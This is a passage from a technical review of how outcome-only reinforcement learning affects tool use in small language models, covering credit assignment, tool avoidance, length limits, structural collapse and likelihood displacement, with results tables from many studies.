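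Failed calls also lead to more calls. When the researchers tested the model after step 500, it made another call in the next turn 89.4% of the time if its first call had failed and 11.9% of the time if that call had succeeded. It wrote a median of 2,048 more tokens after a failed first call, compared with 107 after a successful one. In all four models the researchers examined on mathematics, retry rates were higher in wrong rollouts than in correct ones. For the three-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rates were 61% in wrong rollouts and 36% in correct ones.

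A retry in a rollout that ends wrongly gets the same negative advantage as the call it was meant to repair, even if the retry runs without an error. It also makes the rollout longer, which increases the rollout's weight. In the worked example, if the wrong rollout made three calls of 60 tokens each and the correct rollouts made one call each, the first calls of all four rollouts would add up to +24.5 and the two retries would contribute −147. The total would be negative only because of the retries.

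### Worse calls at a steady rate of use

The tool-use rate rose slightly in this run, from an average of 67.8% over the first 200 steps to 72.1% over the remaining 300, so negative credit does not simply make models call their tools less. The average number of calls stayed at about 1.1 in correct rollouts and grew from 1.1 to 2.0 in wrong ones, while the share of calls that ran successfully fell from 69.4% to 48.4%. Although the model did not avoid its tool, it did lose ability. Its accuracy on held-out problems fell from a peak of 39.0% at step 200 to 26.6% by step 500, below the 35% of a reference model without the tool.

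The gradient on the decision to call helps explain why the rate of tool calls can hold steady. Suppose that after a failed call, a model retries 90% of the time and answers otherwise, and that both choices always fail. Retries and answers then all get a negative advantage. Training penalises retries nine times as often as answers, but each penalty on a retry shifts the model's choice only a ninth as far, because retrying is already likely, so the two effects cancel on average. The total credit on tool tokens can therefore be strongly negative while the model keeps calling tools as often as before.

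This cancelling depends on the less likely options being sampled. In a group of eight rollouts, only the most likely token appears at many positions inside a call. A negative advantage then shifts probability to tokens that weren't sampled, and in code most of those are mistakes. This could be how calls get worse without getting rarer, but the study doesn't isolate this effect.

Deng and colleagues found something similar when the tool was a search engine. The probability that the model assigned to its correct responses fell from about step 60, while its reward was still rising. They attribute this to failed rollouts that begin like successful ones, since penalising the failures also makes the search they share less likely. The proportion of valid searches stayed nearly constant until the output turned into random tokens and training collapsed.

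Deng and colleagues then added a penalty to the training objective whenever an update lowered the probability of an action in a rollout with a positive or zero advantage. With the penalty, the chat-tuned three-billion-parameter model reached an average exact match of 0.441, up from 0.336, the best Search-R1 had reached with GRPO before collapsing. The raw model of the same size, which tended to search only once, improved from 0.312 to 0.360, and reached 0.440 when they weakened the protection for its final-answer tokens to discourage it from answering too early. Protecting good actions from the side effects of penalising failures clearly helped, although stopping the collapse may account for much of the gain.

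Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation for failed calls in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*. They trained small Qwen models on tasks that need several tools, and traced the failures to sudden rises in the probability of control tokens, the special markers that open a tool call or end a turn. At first, fragments of these markers appeared inside ordinary replies. Eventually, one model output only a marker that opens a call, followed immediately by one that ends the turn. The model still did comparatively well when the test used a different format, which suggests it had kept the underlying skill.

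This explanation fits the mathematics run less well. The researchers classified calls by the feedback the interpreter returned, such as errors and timeouts, so at least those calls had reached the interpreter. Broken markers and worse programs can both lower the success rate of calls, so readers can't identify the cause from a study that reports only that rate.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* reports a clear case of tool avoidance in a comparison run. The model was trained with ReTool, an earlier method for training models with a code interpreter. It used the tool in only 1.5% of its 25,600 rollouts over 100 training steps, even though the prompt told it to run Python at least once before answering. From the published totals, about 28% of its rollouts with a tool call ended correctly, compared with about 50% of those without. A model trained with TACA, the paper's proposed method, used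 the tool in 75.8% of rollouts. About 55% of its rollouts with a tool call ended correctly, compared with about 25% of those without.

These figures are consistent with the idea that a model drifts towards whichever choice gets more reward, but they combine easy and hard problems and can't show which came first. The two runs had nearly the same training accuracy, 49.2% for ReTool and 48.1% for TACA, so a plot of the reward alone would not have shown the difference.

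### How TACA corrects the credit

TACA stands for Transition-Aware Credit Assignment. It keeps the outcome-only reward and makes three changes to training.

For each question, Advantage Projection averages the advantage over all tool-call tokens. If the average is negative, it adds the same amount to each token's advantage so that the total becomes zero. In the worked example, the average is −122 / 300, or −0.41. After the correction, tool tokens have an advantage of +1.22 in the correct rollouts and −0.82 in the wrong one. The difference between correct and wrong rollouts stays the same, so training still favours the calls that led to right answers.

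Decision Contrast acts on the choice between calling the tool and answering. It compares the average reward of rollouts that used the tool with that of rollouts that didn't, for the same question:

contrast = n / (n + η) × (average reward with tool − average reward without)

Here n is the size of the smaller set and η is a constant that reduces the contrast when one set has few rollouts. TACA adds a multiple of the contrast to the tokens that open a tool call and subtracts it from the tokens that open a direct answer. Suppose four of the six rollouts that use the tool are correct, and one of the two that answer directly is correct. The averages are 0.67 and 0.50. With η set to 2 for illustration, the contrast is 0.5 × 0.17, or about 0.08.

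Decision Contrast favours direct answers whenever those did better, so it doesn't always reward tool use. It is zero when every rollout for a question makes the same choice, so it can't get a model to start calling a tool again once it has stopped altogether.

Supervised Replay stores tool calls from correct rollouts and trains the model to reproduce up to 32 of them at each update, in their original contexts. The examples come from the model's own attempts, unlike the demonstrations in a cold start. Replay still credits all the calls in a rollout together, so a useless or failed call enters the store if the rollout ends with a correct answer.

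The researchers trained four small models on mathematics problems and averaged their accuracy over six benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO without tool | Multi-turn GRPO with tool | TACA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.3% | 28.6% | 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 36.4% | 39.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | not reported | 42.6% | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | not reported | 13.6% | 15.2% |

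For the smallest Qwen model, training with the tool brought almost no benefit until TACA corrected the credit assignment. With this correction, the model's average unit-test score on programming problems also rose from 42.0 to 53.7, and the share of tasks it completed in a simulated online shop rose from 56.8% to 67.2%.

Removing one component at a time lowered the smallest Qwen model's average from 33.2% to 30.3% without Advantage Projection, 30.6% without Decision Contrast and 30.2% without Supervised Replay. Together, these drops are nearly twice the 4.6 percentage points that the whole method gains over multi-turn GRPO, so the components must depend on one another. The researchers trained with a single random seed, and the drops are too similar to rank the components. The results also don't show how much of the original decline came from negative credit, because two of the three changes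 would help even a model whose tool credit was positive. But Advantage Projection, which acts only when the total is negative, added about three points to the other two.

### Generation limits as hidden length penalties

Every training program limits how long a rollout can run. A search model that reaches the limit before it writes its answer gets a reward of 0, and the shared advantage then penalises every search it made. Long rollouts therefore get lower rewards, even though the reward has no term for length.

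Suppose a model that makes six searches answers 40% of questions correctly when it finishes, but the limit cuts off 60% of its rollouts. Its expected reward is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. With three searches it is right 30% of the time when it finishes, but the limit cuts off only 10% of rollouts, so its expected reward is 0.27. Training then favours three searches, although six would give better answers if the limit were high enough. Answering from memory with 20% accuracy would have an expected reward of 0.20, which is higher than with six searches but lower than with three.

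*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, a paper from Leiden University, provides the most detailed evidence. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-0.8B on MuSiQue using GRPO, with a limit of 8,192 tokens and ten turns. Each search added five passages to the text, which quickly used up the token limit. At the start, between 62% and 68% of rollouts hit that limit, and nearly three quarters produced no valid answer.

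They compared three rewards, with three random seeds each: exact match, as in Search-R1; token F1; and token F1 with a floor, which gave a score of 0.1 to a well-formed rollout whose answer shared no words with the reference. The training columns below show the longest run with each reward, from step 1 to step 310. Average exact match is the mean of three runs on seven question sets, using each run's best result up to step 180. The last column covers test questions that need several linked facts.

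| Reward | Searches per rollout | Tokens per rollout | Rollouts at the token limit | Average exact match | Test rollouts without a usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 6.6 → 3.4 | 6,435 → 3,694 | 63% → 1% | 0.305 | 12.7% |
| Token F1 with floor | 6.5 → 4.3 | 6,360 → 4,730 | 63% → 1% | 0.307 | 5.0% |
| Exact match | 6.5 → 6.2 | 6,380 → 6,031 | 62% → 36% | 0.271 | 22.8% |

With token F1 as the reward, the model halved its searches even though the reward had no length term. It still averaged more than three searches per question, so this was not tool avoidance.

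Searches barely fell with exact match, and the way GRPO compares rollouts may explain the difference. In a group of five, for example, two rollouts might finish with a wrong answer while the limit cuts off the other three. Exact match scores all five 0, so the model learns nothing from the group. If the two wrong answers are well formed but share no words with the reference, the reward with a floor gives them 0.1 each. GRPO then divides by the small standard deviation, which turns this difference into advantages of +1.22 for the finished rollouts and −0.82 for the unfinished ones. Every search in the unfinished rollouts gets the −0.82. Plain token F1 has a similar effect when a finished answer overlaps with the reference.

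Exact match also gave the worst test results, for much the same reason. The models trained on it failed more often to finish. Among rollouts that finished after two searches, they scored slightly better than the others, with 0.386 against 0.378 for token F1 and 0.341 with the floor.

All nine runs beat the untrained model's 0.092, and the best, trained on token F1, reached 0.352. Up to step 180, exact match was the worst of the three rewards with every seed. If the reward made no difference, the chance of exact match coming last all three times would be 1 in 27, and the chance of any one reward doing so would be 1 in 9. Over each seed's full training length, exact match came last with only two of the three seeds, so it may just learn more slowly. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite order in models of three billion parameters and above,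 because models trained on plain token F1 stopped giving final answers.

The Leiden researchers hypothesise that the token limit explains why searches fell, but their evidence is correlational. In every run, the share of rollouts that hit the limit had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with the share that gave no valid answer. Reward tended to be lower when more rollouts hit the limit, with correlations between −0.44 and −0.52 for the two F1 rewards. The researchers expected a weaker link for exact match, but the correlations were −0.50, −0.38 and −0.20, so the prediction clearly held for only one seed.

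All nine runs used the same limit. Doubling it would be a more direct test, because the number of searches should then fall less. The researchers also note that Qwen3.5's earlier training may already have favoured concise tool use, and they ran no control to rule this out. In seven of the nine runs, versions of the model that searched more had higher exact match scores on the test questions, so searching less did not in itself improve the answers.

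*Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) offers some support from models that reason without tools. A fixed token budget shortened their output even though the reward had no length term. But several problems shared one budget, so using more tokens on one left fewer for the others, which is a stronger pressure to be brief than an ordinary limit. Explicit length penalties in the same experiments drove accuracy to zero.

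Explicit penalties don't always do so much damage. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) trains an agent to judge computer programs. With a length penalty that was always on, the agent's median number of turns fell from 10 to 7, and one measure of success fell from 62.3% to 59.1%. The penalty from a token limit may do similar harm, but it is harder to notice because it isn't in the reward function.

A training program can reduce the penalty for hitting a limit. *FrogNano* (2026), which trains a coding agent, gives a reward of 0.5 to a rollout that solves its task but reaches a limit on length, turns or time. Its separate penalty for long solutions counts only the tokens the model writes, so a long tool result does not add to the penalty. This partial credit works for code because tests can check the program even if the agent never marks the task as finished. If a search model reaches a limit before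 answering, there is no answer to check.

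## Telling tool avoidance from other changes in call counts

A model that makes fewer tool calls than before may be avoiding its tool, or it may have learned to do as well with fewer. It may also still be trying to use the tool but writing calls that the program can't read, or its whole output may be breaking down. Only some of these are problems, and the problems need different remedies.

Several measurements besides the tool-use rate help distinguish tool avoidance from other changes in call counts. The valid-call rate is the share of attempted calls that the program can run, and the valid-answer rate is the share of rollouts that end in a well-formed answer. Closed-book accuracy identifies the questions that the model can't answer from memory, and accuracy on those questions when the tool is available shows whether the model still gets what it needs from the tool.

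| Cause of the fall | Tool-use rate | Valid-call rate | Valid-answer rate | Accuracy on questions memory can't answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool avoidance | Falls towards zero | Little change while calls last | Stays high | Falls towards zero |
| Economy | Stays high where the tool is needed | Steady or rising | Stays high | Steady or rising |
| Malformed calls | Steady if the log counts attempts, falling if it counts only calls that ran | Falls | Often stays high | Falls |
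| Training collapse | Falls, often suddenly | Falls | Falls | Falls |

The training run in *MultiAgent-OPD* looks like avoidance by these measures, because its tool-use rate dropped to zero while almost every attempt began to produce a final answer. Most published training runs are harder to classify because papers often report only the call count and the reward.

### What the model can do without its tool

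A model's accuracy with a tool can stay the same during training even as the tool stops improving it. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly without a search engine. With one, it answers 20 more correctly but gets 5 of the original 40 wrong, for a total of 55. Later in training, it scores 55 both with and without the search engine. Its score with the search engine hasn't changed, so only a test without it reveals the difference.

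*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) separates these effects for models that can crop and zoom into an image. Training with an outcome-only reward reduced the number of answers the tool spoiled more reliably than it increased the number the tool corrected. You can't see this difference from a call count, because calls can become less harmful without changing in number.

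*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) tested what a model knows by having it answer each mathematics problem 1,024 times without a tool. Hard problems need a large sample. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, eight attempts will all fail about 92% of the time, so the problem will usually look impossible. But with 1,024 attempts, a model could also find the answer by guessing. Answers in AIME, an American school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Requiring a success rate of at least a few percent is therefore safer than counting any success as knowledge.

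As released, before any of the training in the paper, the open model Qwen3-8B made an average of 2.2 tool calls on problems it solved more than 90% of the time without help. It often made no calls on problems it solved less than 20% of the time. A low tool-use rate on hard questions after training therefore doesn't show that the training caused it. The rate must also have fallen from its level before training.

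Researchers also need to remeasure closed-book accuracy as training proceeds. In the runs by Tang and colleagues, the share of questions the model could answer without searching nearly doubled between steps 100 and 300. If researchers sorted the questions only at the start, a model that stopped searching for facts it had learned during training would appear to be avoiding its tool.

### Fewer calls without a loss of accuracy

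*Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) reports a clear case of more economical tool use in models that solve AIME problems with Python. In one version, the average number of code blocks per response fell during training from 4.4 to about 3.5 at peak performance, while the share of responses containing code rose from 86% to more than 95%. The model used its tool on more problems but made fewer calls on each. In another version, the average rose from 1.9 code blocks per response to about 2.7.

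In *ASTER*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) also saw calls fall early in reinforcement learning and then level off, while accuracy improved and a growing share of the code ran successfully. They say the model learned to leave out redundant calls. Calls increased again when they raised the limit on a rollout's length from 18,000 to 32,000 tokens, so the earlier limit may have caused part of the fall. But they also removed the problems that the model always solved, and the harder problems that remained could have raised the count too.

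Fewer calls can also accompany better results when the reward favours calling. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) added 0.1 to the reward for each call, up to a limit, and still found that fewer, more deliberate calls often worked better.

In the retrained Search-R1 models from May 2026, changing the prompt to state how many searches the model could make reduced searching without lowering accuracy in one run, but lowered accuracy in another. With this prompt, a chat-tuned three-billion-parameter model trained on NQ with PPO averaged 2.24 searches per question instead of 3.67, and its average test score was 0.359 instead of 0.356. The same kind of model trained on HotpotQA averaged 1.80 searches instead of 3.98, but its score was 0.329 instead of 0.403. It had stopped making some searches that it needed, but it was not avoiding the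 tool, since it still searched nearly twice per question. These are single runs, each measured at its best checkpoint, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

### Calls that never reach the tool

A model with a code interpreter can write a program that never runs. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) describes a system that runs code only when the model writes a particular stop marker. If the model doesn't write the marker straight after the code, the interpreter may never start.

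Suppose 80 of 100 rollouts contain code, but only 40 include the marker needed to run it. A measure like ToRL's code ratio, which looks for code in the response, gives 80%, while a log of programs that ran gives 40%. If only the second figure falls during training, the model is still attempting tool calls. Fixing the format may then help more than changing the reward for correct answers.

A temporary fall early in training can have a similar cause. *Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025) trained models to solve mathematics problems with code. The share of responses containing code consistently dipped at first, then rose well above its starting level. The paper attributes the dip to the models' early difficulty in generating code. Someone who stopped the run during the dip could have mistaken it for tool avoidance. The average count later settled between one and two calls per response, and more than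 90% of correct responses that used code ran it only once.

Calls can also reach the interpreter and fail there. In the mathematics run described earlier, for example, the success rate of calls fell while the tool-use rate rose slightly. Valid calls and successful calls therefore need separate counts.

### Search counts that grow and then drop to zero

The May 2026 models show how different a call count can look at different points in one run, even with a working search engine.

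In the PPO runs, the number of searches per question generally rose towards three, the most the turn limit allowed at one search per turn. Two seven-billion-parameter models trained with PPO on NQ peaked at about four. The GRPO runs mostly levelled off between one and two. The raw three-billion-parameter models trained with GRPO stayed at one search per question, whether the question needed one fact or several. That count is low, but it suggests that they searched on nearly every question, so it isn't avoidance.

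Most runs then fell to zero. In a representative selection, the test score and the search count both peaked within the first 50 to 200 steps and crashed by the end. In this training collapse, the models stopped writing valid search tags, and some filled their reasoning with rows of exclamation marks. The drop to zero with a random search engine also happened within about 150 steps, so timing alone doesn't distinguish collapse from avoidance.

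The valid-answer rate can also be slow to reflect a breakdown in the model's output. In one GRPO run, a model was asked who Jared Kushner's father-in-law is. Its reasoning began in English and turned into fragments of other languages and computer code. After four invalid attempts it answered "Donald Trump", which earned the full reward. The same run contained 88 correct responses with more than 30 characters from non-Latin alphabets. For English questions, a count of such characters is easy to compute and can detect a breakdown before it shows in the reward.

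### Structural collapse of control tokens

Hao and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on 300 questions from BFCL-V3, a benchmark that requires several tool calls over a conversation. They tracked the models' breakdown by sorting outputs into well-formed calls, ordinary replies, text polluted with stray markers, and collapsed outputs with almost no content. They call this breakdown "structural collapse" because the model loses the structure that separates a tool call from a reply.

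Their best evidence comes from testing the models on a different benchmark, ACEBench, using both the call format from training and ACEBench's own format. The table gives average scores for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training | BFCL-V3 | ACEBench, training format | ACEBench, its own format |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| GRPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.8 |
| GRPO alternating with corrections | 20.0 | 21.6 | 8.8 |
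| The same, with written reflections | 25.8 | 25.8 | 12.0 |

After GRPO, the model scored zero in the format it had trained with but did almost as well as before in the other format, so the training mostly damaged its use of particular markers. This evidence covers only simple tasks, though, because every version of the model scored zero on ACEBench's multi-turn conversations when it used the benchmark's own format.

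Alternating reinforcement learning with supervised training prevented the collapse. When every attempt at a question failed, Hao and colleagues trained the model on a correct solution. In the last row of the table, they also trained it on written comments about its own attempts. The BFCL-V3 score of the slightly larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, fell from 12.5 to 1.5 with GRPO alone but rose to 23.3 with corrections. Mixing correct solutions into the same updates as the model's own attempts did not prevent the collapse in either model.

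The corrections made the model dependent on one format. Its score in the other format fell to less than half of what it had been before training, as the last column shows.

Structural collapse can also make the call count depend on how calls are counted. When the output is only an opening marker and an end-of-turn marker, counting opening markers gives one call, but counting executed calls gives none.

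### Lazy Likelihood Displacement

The fall in the probability of correct responses that Deng and colleagues found has a name, Lazy Likelihood Displacement. It means that training fails to make correct responses more likely, or makes them less likely, even though they have positive advantages. Incorrect responses can become less likely at the same time. For a response with several turns, the measure is

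change = sum over turns of (ln p_new − ln p_old)

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities of the model's own text in that turn before and after training. Retrieved passages don't count. Displacement occurs when the change is negative or close to zero. Small losses add up over a long response: if each of 200 tokens becomes 1% less likely, the whole response becomes about 87% less likely.

This can happen because one set of weights produces all the responses. An update that makes a wrong response less likely also affects correct ones that resemble it, and the side effect is larger when the wrong response already had a low probability. Search models often meet both conditions. Their failed and successful rollouts share searches, and passages from a search engine differ from the text a model would write, which lowers the probability of whatever the model writes next. Deng and colleagues found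 that this probability fell further with each round of tool use.

In Deng and colleagues' run with a three-billion-parameter model, the probability of correct responses was level at first, declined slowly from about step 60 and dropped steeply after step 120 as the gradients exploded. When responses are less likely, the next update has larger side effects, which lower the probability further. The researchers call this a "death spiral".

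One experiment tested the effect of a single update, using those of the first 50 training questions that had both correct and incorrect responses. For each question, it restored the same model, applied one GRPO update and measured how the likelihood of the responses changed. Between steps 120 and 140, correct responses became less likely on more than half of the questions. This is direct evidence that the updates were making correct responses less likely, but it doesn't prove that the loss caused the collapse.

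Their penalty on updates that make good actions less likely gives better evidence about the cause. Without it, training collapsed at around step 200. A weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse to about step 220, and a weight of 0.2 prevented it. The raw seven-billion-parameter model's average exact match rose from 0.350 to 0.480. A penalty that keeps probabilities from falling could also stabilize training for other reasons, but the stronger effect at the higher weight fits their explanation.

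Call counts would have given little warning, because the share of valid searches stayed steady. The early signs were a falling probability of correct responses and rising entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads probability across possible next tokens.

Hao and colleagues describe wrong markers becoming more likely, while Deng and colleagues describe right responses becoming less likely. Both could happen in the same run, since probability lost by one continuation goes to others, but neither study tested for the other's pattern. In both studies, tool use broke down without any sign that the model had learned to answer from memory instead.

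### When an answer-only reward leads to more calls

An outcome-only reward can also increase tool use well beyond what a task needs. Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models first on demonstrations of tool use, then on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers. On AIME problems, the number of turns in which the seven-billion-parameter model called a tool rose from 2.2 to 6.8. The three-billion-parameter model increased its calls especially quickly.

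Zeng and colleagues then continued training with a reward that subtracted 0.05 for each call in a correct response. The table gives the seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy and average number of calls. GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems.

| Problems | Before training | Outcome-only reward | With a price on calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 60.7%, 1.5 calls | 92.3%, 2.2 calls | 92.4%, 0.3 calls |
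| AIME 2024 | 10.4%, 1.4 calls | 40.0%, 4.5 calls | 35.8%, 2.3 calls |
| AIME 2025 | 2.9%, 1.5 calls | 23.3%, 8.6 calls | 24.2%, 2.5 calls |

The additional calls came with much higher accuracy, so the rise alone doesn't prove the calls were wasted. The penalty on calls is a better test. It removed two thirds of them and lowered average accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points, so the model could do without most of them. On GSM8K, the model stopped calling the interpreter for at least 70% of the problems and lost no accuracy. Without the accuracy results, a tool-use rate that low would look like avoidance.

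Zeng and colleagues also compared the trained models' call counts with a "reasonable upper bound." For each problem, they sampled 1,024 attempts from the model before reinforcement learning and took the largest number of calls in any correct solution. The trained models made more calls than the average of these maximums. But a model that has learned to solve harder problems may need longer solutions than the earlier model could complete, so exceeding this bound is weaker evidence of overuse.

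The calls on easy problems are harder to explain by their effect on reward. On GSM8K problems that the original seven-billion-parameter model mostly solved without the tool, access to it lowered accuracy from 97.0% to 91.7%. Some of that drop probably comes from choosing problems by the model's score without the tool, which favours problems it happened to get right by luck. If calls did lower accuracy on easy problems, though, an outcome-only reward would have discouraged them there. The training problems were mostly harder than GSM8K, and a habit of calling the tool that increased reward on them may have carried over to easier ones.

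Penalizing tool calls can also drive them almost to zero. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports this for OTC-PO, which penalizes calls relative to the correct rollout with the fewest calls in its group. After step 300, a 27-billion-parameter model made 0.01 calls per rollout, though call counts for the nine- and four-billion-parameter models did not fall that far. In a longer run, the 27-billion-parameter model's success rate in training also fell. Because the reward penalized calls, these results are not evidence about outcome-only rewards.

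*Learning to Use Tools* (Xu and Wang, 2026) reports a smaller increase in calls, with no penalty or bonus for making them. The model played Countdown, a puzzle that requires combining three or four numbers to reach a target, and could check its arithmetic with a calculator. It was trained on demonstrations and then with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others for the same question. Calls that ran rose from below one per rollout to about one. Accuracy on the first attempt rose from 35.8% to 56.6% after 100 steps and to 60.7% after 200.

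Many of the demonstrations used the calculator once, to correct a mistake or confirm an answer, so the model may simply have learned to follow that pattern more consistently. Xu and Wang counted only calls that the calculator could execute, so fewer malformed calls would also raise the count. The calculator did help. The same algorithm without it reached 50.6% after 100 steps.

When Xu and Wang used GRPO instead, reward and tool use both collapsed after roughly 30 steps. They blame GRPO's division by an unstable standard deviation and its use of groups in which all rewards are the same. Their GRPO run also sampled less varied responses and put ten times as much weight on staying close to the starting model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the algorithm's effect. The falling reward suggests training collapse more than avoidance, but the rate of valid answers would show which it was.

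*ReTool* (2025) reports that during reinforcement learning, the number of correct pieces of code on AIME problems rose from about 1,000 to 5,000, programs became nearly five times as long, and the model called the interpreter earlier in its solutions.

### Code-interpreter runs that settled on few calls

The main contrary cases come from *ASTER*, where Zhang and colleagues started every run from the same model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, and varied the demonstrations. Without demonstrations, and with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the model persistently moved towards minimal tool use. With demonstrations from ReTool, most of which contained one or two calls, its calls increased at first and then dropped to a low level. With demonstrations containing many more calls, it kept using the interpreter heavily and reached higher accuracy.

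| Starting point | Demonstrations first? | Calls during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, in Zeng and colleagues | Yes | Rose from 2.2 to 6.8 turns |
| Countdown model, in Xu and Wang | Yes | Rose from below one to about one |
| Raw models, in *Agent RL Scaling Law* | No | Settled between one and two |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, in *ASTER* | No | Moved towards minimal use |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, in *ASTER* | Yes, with one or two calls | Rose, then fell to a low level |
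| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, in *ASTER* | Yes, with many calls | Stayed high |

One likely reason for the difference is how well each model reasons without a tool. Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved 72.7% of AIME 2025 problems by reasoning alone, while Qwen2.5-7B solved 2.9% before training, even with an interpreter. A strong reasoner gains less from its first clumsy programs, so the reward reinforces them less. In *Agent RL Scaling Law*, raw models came to use code more often without demonstrations, which supports this explanation. But these studies also differ in their models, problems and limits, and none varies reasoning ability alone.

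The effect of demonstrations is clearer, because *ASTER* changed them and kept the starting model the same. The model could also do better than it did when it made few calls. After the full *ASTER* training, which began with about 4,000 demonstrations that each used the interpreter many times, the model solved 85.0% of AIME 2025 problems.

Zhang and colleagues call the decline in repeated tool use "interaction collapse". The model reasons at length and then runs a short program that checks little. This differs from training collapse because the output stays readable and the answers can be correct. It isn't necessarily tool avoidance either, because a model that runs one trivial check on every problem has a tool-use rate of 100%, even if removing the interpreter would leave its answers unchanged.

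*Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the same difficulty with image tools. It says that a model trained only on answer accuracy almost never used its tools, but it also reports that the model averaged close to one call per question. A model first rewarded for using the tools well averaged three to five calls. Only the tool-use rate would show whether the first model's calls were spread over all the questions or concentrated on a few.

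You also can't tell from the training method's name whether a model's tool calls rose or fell. In *When Credit Turns Against Tools*, the ReTool comparison run used its interpreter in 1.5% of rollouts. Zeng and colleagues also followed ReTool's sequence of demonstrations and reinforcement learning, but their model's calls tripled.

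## Whether answers get worse when the tool is abandoned

A model that abandons its tool loses the answers the tool would have corrected but keeps the ones it would have spoiled. Let m be the model's closed-book accuracy, g the share of its closed-book failures that the tool would correct, and h the share of its closed-book successes that the tool would spoil. Then

loss in accuracy = (1 − m) × g − m × h

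Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly from memory, and using a search engine would correct half of its wrong answers but make 5% of its correct answers wrong. Giving up the search engine lowers its accuracy by 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.17, or 17 percentage points. If the search engine corrected only a tenth of the wrong answers, the loss would be 1 point. On questions the model can't answer from memory at all, the loss equals the share that it would answer correctly with the search engine.

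Two search agents can have the same exact-match score even though one searches and the other answers from memory. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons about reinforcement learning, points out that only the agent that searches will still work on questions whose answers it never memorised.

### Faulty searches and wrong answers

Wang and colleagues trained two chat-tuned Qwen2.5 models with GRPO and an exact-match reward, then checked whether poor searching in the models' rollouts made answers worse. They counted three faults: answering without any search, repeating an identical query, and making an invalid search. The table compares rollouts with at least one fault to rollouts with none, over the seven Search-R1 question sets.

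| Model | Rollouts | Retrieved text contained the answer | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | Faulty | 43.23% | 19.78% |
| 3 billion parameters | Clean | 64.48% | 52.04% |
| 7 billion parameters | Faulty | 37.43% | 17.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | Clean | 67.92% | 56.90% |

Retrieval failures are rollouts whose retrieved text never contained the answer. Faulty rollouts made up 33.3% of these failures for the smaller model and 19.58% for the larger one, so most retrieval failures came from searches with none of the three faults.

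The reported exact-match gap for the smaller model is probably too large. Wang and colleagues report that 23.36% of its rollouts were faulty and that its overall exact match was 36.0%. If the clean 76.64% scored 52.04%, they alone would contribute 39.9 points, more than the total. For the figures to agree, clean rollouts would have to score about 41%, and the gap would be 21 points instead of 32. The retrieval figures do agree with the published overall rate of 59.5%.

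Even the smaller gap doesn't measure how much skipping a search hurts answers, because the faulty group mixes all three faults. A rollout can't retrieve the answer without searching, so the 43% of the smaller model's faulty rollouts that retrieved it must have searched, though badly. At most the other 57%, about 13% of all its rollouts, can have skipped searching.

Hard questions could also cause both the faults and the wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 80% of 100 easy questions correctly and 20% of 100 hard ones, whether or not it makes a fault. If it makes a fault on 10 of the easy questions and 50 of the hard ones, its faulty rollouts are right 30% of the time and its clean ones 59%, a gap of 29 points even though the faults did no harm. Repeated queries are especially likely to mislead in this way, since a model has more reason to repeat a query when the first search found nothing.

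Accuracy on questions where a model skips searching could be misleading in the other direction. If the model already knows the answers to most of these questions, it would do well on them, which would hide the harm from skipping the search on the others.

### The same questions with and without evidence

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, accounted for question difficulty by comparing six agents on the same 830 questions. They came from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard research questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Human annotators marked which documents were sufficient to derive each answer.

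On 366 questions, some agents retrieved at least one of these documents and others retrieved none. The agents that retrieved at least one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others. In the formula, m is close to zero on such questions, so accuracy depends almost entirely on the tool.

The agents differed in ability, which may account for part of the gap. An agent that already suspects the answer can also search for it by name, so prior knowledge can lead it to the evidence. The agents searched a lot, with medians between 14 and 33 searches per question, but more searching did not go with better answers. Where the agents disagreed, the correct ones had made 14 fewer searches on average. The result shows how much worse answers are when an agent misses the evidence, as a model that never searches always does.

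Models can answer more from memory on ordinary question sets. Wang and colleagues report results for chat-tuned models trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine. The seven-billion-parameter model averaged 0.271, against 0.396 for Search-R1, and the three-billion-parameter model averaged 0.224, against 0.336. Going without search therefore lowered the average score by 11 to 13 points, but the drop varied by question set. For the larger model, it was 9 points on TriviaQA and 23 on PopQA, where many questions are about obscure subjects.

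How much accuracy falls also depends on how much the model remembers. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) tested two models without retrieval on 3,869 questions from search benchmarks. DeepSeek had an exact-match score of 36.65% and Qwen3-32B had 18.58%. The paper attributes DeepSeek's score to overlap between its training data and the benchmarks. If both models gave up an equally good search engine, DeepSeek would appear to lose less accuracy on this test, but that would be weak evidence about questions neither model had seen.

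### A visual agent that improved as it stopped zooming

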